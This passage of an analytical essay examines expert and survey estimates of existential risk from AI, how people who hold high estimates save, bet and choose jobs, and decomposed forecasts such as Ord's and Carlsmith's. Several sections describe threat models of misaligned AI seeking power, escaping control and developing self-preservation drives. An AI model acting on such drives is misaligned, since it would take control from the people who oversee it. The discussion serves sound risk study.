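| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A 5% chance of losing at least 800 million people amounts to at least 40 million expected deaths, so even by the experts' estimates, the problem is very large if progress is rapid. But a 5% chance is far too low to say that the experts expect catastrophe within decades, and most people might survive such an event.

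Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by giving governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen before an event on this scale. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules in time.

The choice of cause also depends on how AI compares with other dangers. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow, which leaves most of the risk with pandemics, war and other causes. A donor who accepts these forecasts would consider AI the largest source of danger only if they expected fairly fast progress, and would still have to ask which danger more money could reduce.

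### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

The tournament included only about 30 AI experts. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed far more people, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The group wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part.

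Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about extinction. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The second version added a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5% and the mean about 14%. The third was about human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and the median was 10%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

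AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled in just over a year, but opinion probably shifted less than that. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. The median can therefore jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds, if the share answering 10% or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

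Researchers' expectations about when advanced AI will arrive changed more clearly. AI Impacts asks them when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) put it at 2059. It then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, which shortened the expected wait from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

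These researchers worried about many things besides extinction. When asked in 2024 about the next thirty years, 83% said AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Most (72%) wanted more research on AI safety, but they disagreed about the pace of AI progress: 34% said faster progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% said slower progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes another survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can also want a slowdown to protect jobs, privacy or democracy, so their support for one doesn't show that they expect catastrophe.

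The 2024 sample probably underrepresents staff at leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Some of those staff are very worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, one of whom, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half. But the interviewers found people through their own contacts and spoke to a disproportionate number of safety researchers, so the interviews can't make up for the staff's underrepresentation in the sample.

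### Do the surveys exaggerate the risk?

Several AI researchers criticized the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism.

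Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to how AI Impacts chose people to survey. It had left out the main AI ethics conferences, where she would expect to find researchers with different priorities. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, leaving a sample of junior researchers and people keen to be heard.

Grace replied to criticisms of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Even if those who quit had all been the least worried respondents, the median would still have been 5%. Participants received $50, which should have attracted some people with no interest in the subject. Money for this kind of work had been easy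 to find, so she had little reason to please any particular funder.

Her best evidence comes from people who had hardly considered the matter. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so activists can't have produced that number. Only about 10% of the whole sample described the topic as a particular interest.

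This answers the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it supports another of Dietterich's complaints. He doubted that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis, and those who can't remember ever thinking about the subject clearly haven't done one. Grace largely accepts this and treats the answers as rough guesses, useful mainly because they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. Dietterich's complaint about assuming high-level machine intelligence is weaker, at least for the headline result, because the three main versions of the extinction question did not include that assumption.

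Non-response could still bias the results. In 2023, 15% of the people invited took part, and in 2024, 10% did. The 51% who gave at least a 10% risk in 2024 were about 760 people out of nearly 20,000 invited, or less than 4%. AI Impacts found differences in who replied, but they pointed in different directions. Women were less likely to respond than men and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk.

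In a larger survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The response rate was 4%. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still think first of misinformation or unemployment. But the contrast shows how much more prominent the danger becomes when respondents are asked about it directly.

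### Small changes in wording

Two results from AI Impacts' 2023 survey are hard to reconcile. The median estimate for the probability that people's inability to control AI will cause human extinction was 10%, twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances in general. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Different people answered the two versions of the question, but AI Impacts assigned them at random. Naming a mechanism probably made extinction easier to imagine.

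The dates are even more inconsistent. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. But respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a 50% chance of machines reaching that level on all tasks by 2042, and a 50% chance of all occupations being automated by 2098. Nobody knows why the answers are 56 years apart. AI researchers will seem to largely agree with the existential-risk field about timelines if a reader sees only the earlier date, but hardly at all if the reader sees only the later one.

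The format of the answer can matter even more. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's experiments with members of the public, some people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then estimated the chance of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages, so people who write 5% might mean something far smaller.

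AI Impacts doubts that this explains its results. A researcher who believed in a one-in-a-million risk would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%, and many respondents gave 10%, 25% or more. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably seen other examples of small probabilities, gave similar or slightly higher answers. These are good reasons to think that AI researchers don't mean one in a million, but weaker reasons to think that a researcher who writes 5% would reject 1%.

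People can also agree on a number while meaning very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 AI experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. They used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, than the LEAP experts did in giving a 0.08% to 1% chance for the same year. When the LEAP experts considered a still lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, their median estimate was a 62% chance by 2050.

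Even professional forecasters have made this mistake. The Institute once asked LEAP members what share of the panel would later say that AI in 2030 most resembled the rapid scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. The Institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism, according to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share differs from the probability because a person could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. For the same reason, the 23% is not a valid weight for averaging the panel's catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

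### What a median hides

Median estimates don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. In the 2022 tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. Most of the AI experts gave estimates spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. The middle 90% of non-zero estimates from experts and superforecasters combined ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

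When forecasts vary this much, the choice of average can change the conclusion. Suppose three forecasters give 0.0001%, 0.4% and 30%. Their median is 0.4% and their mean is about 10%. Their geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three probabilities multiplied together, is about 0.1%. Neel Nanda's argument for working on AI requires a risk of at least 1%, which only the mean reaches.

Which average to use depends on how much one trusts each forecaster. Someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. The 2023 survey of AI researchers would then imply a risk of about 16% rather than 5%. But the mean depends heavily on the most worried respondents. In 2024, the 26% of researchers who gave at least a 25% chance contributed at least 6.5 points of the 18.2% mean. If their estimates are too high, the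 mean will be too high as well, but the median will hardly be affected.

AI Impacts' question combines extinction with disempowerment, and Grace suspects that literal extinction is only a small part of what respondents have in mind. In written comments, some of them mentioned other bad outcomes instead. The median researcher's estimate for extinction alone is therefore at most the reported 5% or 10%, and may be well below that.

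### Why AI experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field belonged to.

The respondents' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that could escape control, and expected it to develop drives for self-preservation. Across both groups, 51% expected self-preservation drives, 35% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving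 AI, and 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some of those who thought the risks overstated must also have thought they deserved attention.

Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field suggests that explaining such concepts clearly would be a good place to start.

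However, people who find the danger implausible may know less about it because they have little reason to read about it. In AI Impacts' much larger sample, researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, which gives little support to the idea that ignorance keeps estimates low. The superforecasters in the tournament also kept their low estimates after months of considering the arguments.

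Brief exposure to the arguments does seem to change newcomers' minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The median attendee put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40 to 60% before the event and 60 to 80% afterwards, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the results fit the tournament's pattern, in which people who have heard the arguments before seldom change their minds when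 they hear them again.

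## What people who hold the belief do with their savings, careers and grants

Writing 25% on a survey form commits no one to anything, so sceptics often ask whether people who expect a catastrophe live as though they do. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeats a story from the psychologist Paul Bloom. He met a computer science professor who gave AI a 99% chance of driving humanity extinct in about ten years, and asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor dodged the question, and Bloom suspected that the man's views had no effect on how he lived.

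Other people in the field have changed their lives a good deal. Their conduct is evidence about whether they mean what they say and whether the belief affects which problems they work on or fund. It is weaker evidence about their sincerity than sceptics tend to assume.

### Savings and family plans

In late 2026, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how they manage their money. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, summarise their answers:

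| Person | Estimate | Period | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% for extinction, unless humanity changes course | A century | Pays in the maximum |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% for catastrophe or extinction | His lifetime, mostly the next 2 to 20 years | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Over 50% for extinction | Ten years | Stopped about a decade ago |
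| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% for extinction | Possibly five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% for catastrophe or extinction | Several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly Google DeepMind | Thinks extinction possible | None given | Has changed nothing |

Six people can't represent a field, but in this group the size of the estimate is a poor guide to who saves, since the two people with the highest estimates still save. The two who don't are the ones who both put the chance of extinction above 50% and gave a date within ten years.

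Soares does not save for retirement, he said in an October 2026 interview reported in Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. He hasn't contributed for a decade to the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, that he has from his time at Google, though this alone would show little because nobody can pay into a former employer's 401(k). If he is wrong about the danger, he will have lost ten years of contributions and the growth on them. He doesn't consider extinction inevitable, and works full time to prevent it.

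Krueger has chosen not to have children and has turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI after four years, wrote in a post quoted in VICE's *Another OpenAI Researcher Quit—and Said He's 'Pretty Terrified'* that when he thinks about where to raise a future family or how much to save, he can't help wondering whether humanity will make it that far. He has not described any decision based on these doubts.

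*他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) reprints in Chinese an older Business Insider article about a more extreme case, a researcher using the name Henry. He thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would become powerful enough within a few years to threaten everyone's survival. He donated a third of his income to AI safety organisations and had given up dating to concentrate on his work. He was also building a shelter against engineered pathogens, for less than $10,000 including three years of food. The shelter made sense only if he expected a disaster that some people could survive.

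There is also a good deal of hearsay. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a personal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its title from a conversation at a London party in 2022. An alignment researcher told the writer that nobody at his workplace paid in more than the minimum, because they all doubted they would need it. Several readers replied that they were still contributing. Another said that progress in AI had made them regret every payment into their Australian pension, more because very late dates for advanced AI now seemed unlikely than because their median date had moved.

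Someone who stops saving may not expect to die, either. Elon Musk has told people not to worry about retirement savings because he expects AI to make everyone rich. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), the economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon describe spending more on holidays, but the piece is mainly about economic upheaval. Gleave also expects upheaval, but he is saving more because AI might destroy jobs, including his own. He has bought shares in companies that supply AI computing and memory chips, and keeps about half his portfolio in global index funds.

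### Why an ordinary pension proves little

Someone who puts a 17% chance on dying within a decade, roughly what Buck Shlegeris's and Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of AI takeover imply, still has an 83% chance of needing money afterwards. How much less should they save? In a simple textbook model, a person divides their money between spending now and spending in retirement, cares equally about both if they live, and gets the same benefit from each doubling of their spending. If p is the chance of living to use the savings, then:

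best share to save = p / (1 + p)

Someone certain to survive would save 50%. With an 83% chance of survival, they would save 45%, a reduction that friends and colleagues would never notice. With a 30% chance, they would save 23%. The share comes close to zero only when death is very likely.

Yampolskiy saves because his 99.9% estimate leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would prefer not to be poor if that happens. On this model, that chance justifies saving about a thousandth of his money, not paying in the maximum. However, his estimate covers a century and assumes that humanity doesn't change course, so he may think he has a fair chance of reaching retirement.

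*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a simpler rule, in which readers estimate the probability that transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that it arrives before they retire would save 40% of the usual amount. But this rule treats savings as worthless if transformative AI arrives, whereas Gleave worries that he might survive its arrival, be unable to find work and need his savings more than ever.

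One reader of the essay about the London party pointed out that savers can often withdraw their contributions to American retirement accounts early. The accounts also have tax advantages and some protection from creditors, so paying into one may cost little for a person with a short timeline.

According to *You can't really bet on doom*, research on spending before death finds that even people who know they are dying change their financial behaviour surprisingly little. There are moderate effects on donations and investment, but not much else changes apart from medical costs. The essay's explanation for why people with abnormal beliefs live normal lives is mostly social. Society offers a clear plan for people who expect to retire, but not for those who expect the world to end. Someone trying to persuade officials that AI is dangerous also has good reason not to spend their pension early,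 because it could make them look like a crank.

So Bloom's professor may have been sincere, although at 99% within ten years he should have given his audience a better answer than we would expect from someone at 17%. We should expect only small adjustments from people with lower estimates. One contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* still saves for retirement but has made other changes, spending more freely, giving only to existential risk reduction and moving into a career in AI.

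### Bets that the optimist pays first

An ordinary bet on human extinction can't work, because a pessimist who won would be dead and unable to collect. The economist Bryan Caplan, an optimist, therefore paid first when he bet Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that AI would not end the world before 1 January 2030. He gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

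If p is the chance of extinction, Yudkowsky's expected repayment is (1 − p) × $200, so p must be above 50% for it to be less than the $100 he received. This ignores the benefit to him of having the money thirteen years early. For Caplan, doubling his money in thirteen years is a real return of about 5.5% a year, and he described the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that.

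The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. He was right about the money, because even a pessimist who is certain of doom gains from such a bet only if its terms are better than a bank loan's. Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck for humanity's benefit.

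In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), a second pessimist, Greg Colbourn, accepts $250 up front against $500 on the same date. With less than four years to run, the bet implies a real interest rate of at least 19%. Colbourn had already made a much larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Colbourn must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

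The discussion under Grilo's post shows how hard it is to infer someone's beliefs from a bet. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn could simply borrow €10,000, donate it and repay about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and could become more expensive. He also thought there was about a 50% chance he wouldn't have to repay, and expected his risky investments to more than double if humanity survived. But his main motives were to slow AI down and to show publicly that he was serious. Others objected that bets made for publicity make bets a less reliable measure of what people believe.

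Another obstacle is that the optimist has to trust a pessimist, who expects to be dead by then, to keep enough money for repayment. Setting the money aside would solve that problem but remove the point of the bet, because a pessimist with a spare €20,000 could donate or spend it straight away. Colbourn considered using his house as security and had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Grilo took the bet because he needed only 60% of the repayment to come out ahead and expected about 90%.

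Bets on less final outcomes avoid these difficulties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, will win $5,000 from Caplan if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that the loser pays after the result is clear. Karnofsky breaks even at a probability of one in six. But he wins in the event of either extraordinary growth or disaster, so the bet shows only that he thinks some extreme outcome is reasonably likely.

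### What interest rates suggest

Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, which he thinks anyone who took the view seriously would do. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied similar reasoning to whole economies, first in a 2023 essay and then in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. If people expect to die soon, saving is less attractive. If they expect to be far richer soon, saving is also less attractive, because an extra dollar is worth more to them now than it will be later. In either case lenders would demand a higher return and borrowers would accept one. A standard approximation is:

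r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and γ equal to 1, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far too low to suggest that investors expected either explosive growth or extinction within about thirty years, and the three economists concluded that investors were betting against short timelines.

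Under the formula, low interest rates are strong evidence that investors don't expect an imminent boom, but weak evidence about whether they accept a moderate risk of extinction. A 17% chance of dying within ten years is a yearly risk of about 1.9%, so it would add about 1.9 percentage points to the interest rate if everyone in the economy believed it. The Summit's median of 25% before 2100, spread evenly and counted entirely as extinction, would add about 0.4 points. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide a rise that small.

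They also don't show that AI safety researchers are insincere. Researchers own so little of the world's wealth that interest rates would barely move even if all of them stopped saving. A few well-informed investors can normally correct a price by betting against it, but the prospect of extinction makes that difficult. Someone who expects rates to rise can sell long-term bonds short, but this pays off only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the profit. Borrowing to spend now doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds, but Colbourn's trouble with the banks shows that a person can soon run out of lenders.

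People may also react to the prospect of AI by saving more, as Gleave does. If enough people saved more because they feared for their jobs, or wanted to own a share of the companies that replaced them, interest rates could fall even if everyone expected radical change. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In a model like the one above, a fall means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, so it doesn't support the idea that each release made them more afraid of dying.

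### Leaving an AI company, or staying

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, writing that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he left with no equity, because he had been at Anthropic for four months and staff must stay six before they own any of their shares. His statement is more credible because he gave up money and no longer gains if Anthropic's valuation rises.

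His resignation is better evidence about his own beliefs than about his employer's conduct. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but was worried about what it might do as the pressure grew. He also thinks current models can't cause extinction.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what staff believe. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Hubinger stayed at the company, and he and Coxon seem to disagree less about the danger than about what an employee can do about it.

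People who think AI might kill everyone and still build it usually offer one of a few justifications, which NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* sets out. They say that the benefits may be worth the risk, that nobody can learn to make dangerous systems safe without building them, or that a less careful rival will get there first if one company stops. A selfish employee has a further reason to stay, because resigning would give up a large salary and barely change the risk. Someone can therefore think the risk is high and keep working at an AI company, just as they can keep saving.

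Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril. Alex Turner had a different objection and left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon. Far more people have spoken up without leaving. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the American government to regulate the technology and slow it down, according to Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'*. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and people can support regulation without expecting extinction.

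### Near dates, future people and the choice of cause

Most of this personal conduct has nothing to do with future generations. Soares's pension, Henry's shelter and Coxon's warning about "our lives" all concern people alive now. One parent in the field spends two-thirds of their time in San Francisco while their wife and child live in Boston, and would probably settle in Boston if they still expected AGI to take 30 years. The parent lives this way because they now expect AGI sooner. They may also care about people in the year 30,000, but that would not explain the arrangement, because the long future would be equally valuable on either timeline.

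Grilo still strongly endorses total utilitarianism, which gives future people full weight, and 78% of his past donations went to a fund that mainly supports AI safety. By contrast with those who expect catastrophe, he now puts the yearly risk of extinction over the next decade at one in ten million. That low estimate was enough for him to prefer funding animal welfare, which is where his winnings from Colbourn would go.

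Organisations' choices are harder to interpret. In 2025 the careers adviser 80,000 Hours announced that it would put most of its new effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI, while keeping its existing articles on other problems online. It said that AGI might arrive within a few years, possibly by 2030, and that too few people were preparing for the risks. But it had ranked AI among its top problems since 2016, largely because it had earlier turned its attention towards future generations. The near date explains why it narrowed its focus in 2025.

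The largest funder in the field has not concentrated on one cause. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, farm animal welfare and catastrophic risks. In 2023 it planned to give about $100 million a year for three years to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save and improve lives. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's funding, estimated that Coefficient Giving spent about $46 million on AI safety that year. These figures leave out most of its programmes, and its AI spending has probably grown since, but they show that a funder of much of the work on existential risk was also paying for malaria prevention on a large scale.

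Karnofsky gave the reasons in a 2016 essay, *Worldview Diversification*. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as the belief that future people matter enormously. He argued that a funder with a great deal of money should put substantial resources behind each worldview it finds plausible. Extra money does less good as a field's best opportunities run out, and nobody can be sure which worldview is right. Supporting several also lets the funder build up knowledge it can use if its views change. A funder could accept a 25% chance of catastrophe and still follow this policy if it doubted that another $100 million for AI safety would lower the chance by much. The policy is much less useful as a guide for someone donating $1,000, because that is too little to exhaust any field's best opportunities.

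Members of the effective altruism movement are similarly divided. In repeated surveys, Rethink Priorities has found that the most involved members lean towards AI and other existential risks, while less involved members give relatively more weight to global poverty. Involvement exposes people to both arguments about future generations and forecasts of early AGI, so these cause ratings alone can't show which changes their minds.

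## Evidence for and against catastrophe within decades

No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can estimate the chance of one from past frequencies. People who do estimate it usually break the event into steps, judge how likely each step is, and multiply the probabilities. For AI, judgements about when AGI will arrive now rest partly on measurement, while judgements about whether it would lead to catastrophe rest almost entirely on argument.

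### How Ord and Carlsmith reached their numbers

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 10%. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give the calculation behind it:

P(catastrophe from AI by 2120) = P(AGI by 2120) × P(catastrophe if AGI arrives) = 50% × 20% = 10%

For the same hundred years, Ord put the risk at about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He asked readers to trust only the order of magnitude, since each figure could easily be three times higher or lower. His 10% for AI could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA thought even this range was too confident for such a subject, and he couldn't tell what the 10% covered. Ord mostly discusses an AI system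 seizing control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power.

Ord gave no new numbers in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, because he thought none of his earlier estimates had changed much. He thought the risk from nuclear war had gone up and the risk from climate change had gone down. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear overall direction.

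Ord has since published a more specific forecast. In 2026 he gave a 50% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2038 and a 90% chance that it would arrive within about a century. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. If he still thought there was a 20% chance of catastrophe once such AI arrived, the risk for the century would be about 18%, and 10 of those 18 points would come from AI that arrives by 2038. Ord hasn't published that calculation and may no longer hold the 20%. On these assumptions, the total risk would be less than double his earlier estimate, but more than half of it would now fall within the lifetimes of most people alive today.

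Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a longer chain, with six claims about the period up to 2070. Superforecasters later reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities. Each probability below assumes that the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that can plan, strategise and outperform people in important fields become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
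| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 25% |
| The problem grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

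"High-impact" here means roughly a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the first four rows gives the chance of a failure on that scale, which is about 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. They disagree much more about whether such a failure would grow into the disempowerment of everyone, to which Carlsmith gave a 40% chance and the superforecasters gave 5%. So a large part of this dispute is about whether people could regain control after things had gone badly wrong, and much less of it is about whether AI will be powerful or hard to align.

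The 0.2% is probably lower than what the superforecasters believed, since they gave 1% when they estimated the whole chain with a single probability. Carlsmith raised his own estimate from 5% to more than 10% within about a year. He had warned in the report that he was assigning subjective probabilities to "imprecisely operationalized claims".

Critics think this method pulls estimates down. Erik Jenner, commenting on an analysis that combined many people's answers to a chain of this kind, pointed out that some respondents will write something near 50% for every step because anything else feels overconfident. Others won't imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Six answers of 50% multiply to less than 2%, whatever the person thinks about catastrophe. Nate Soares of MIRI added that many different things could each lead to disaster, so it may be more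 natural to list what has to go right. To use invented numbers, if survival requires five conditions and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of catastrophe. Both ways of dividing up the problem influence the estimate, and someone who gets 2% from one and 67% from the other has mostly learned that their intuitions are inconsistent.

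Carlsmith's chain also covers only misaligned systems. An estimate for all AI risk would have to add deliberate misuse and what *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls systemic risks, in which no single AI system misbehaves.

### When AGI might arrive

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The figure had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Other organisations estimate a doubling time closer to four months.

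At that slower rate, if models could manage 16 hours of work in spring 2026, they would manage a working year, about 2,000 hours, in the middle of 2028. Many short timelines rest on this kind of arithmetic. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours and warns that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable, because METR has too few tasks that long. The most widely quoted evidence for short timelines therefore covers tasks of up to about two working days, and any forecast for longer tasks is an extrapolation.

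A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept. The tasks are mainly in software and similar work, where a computer can check the answer. AI developers have made their fastest progress on such problems because a model can attempt them thousands of times and learn from what succeeds. Ord contrasts these tasks with running a café at a profit. To learn that by the same method, an AI system would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés. He adds that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI.

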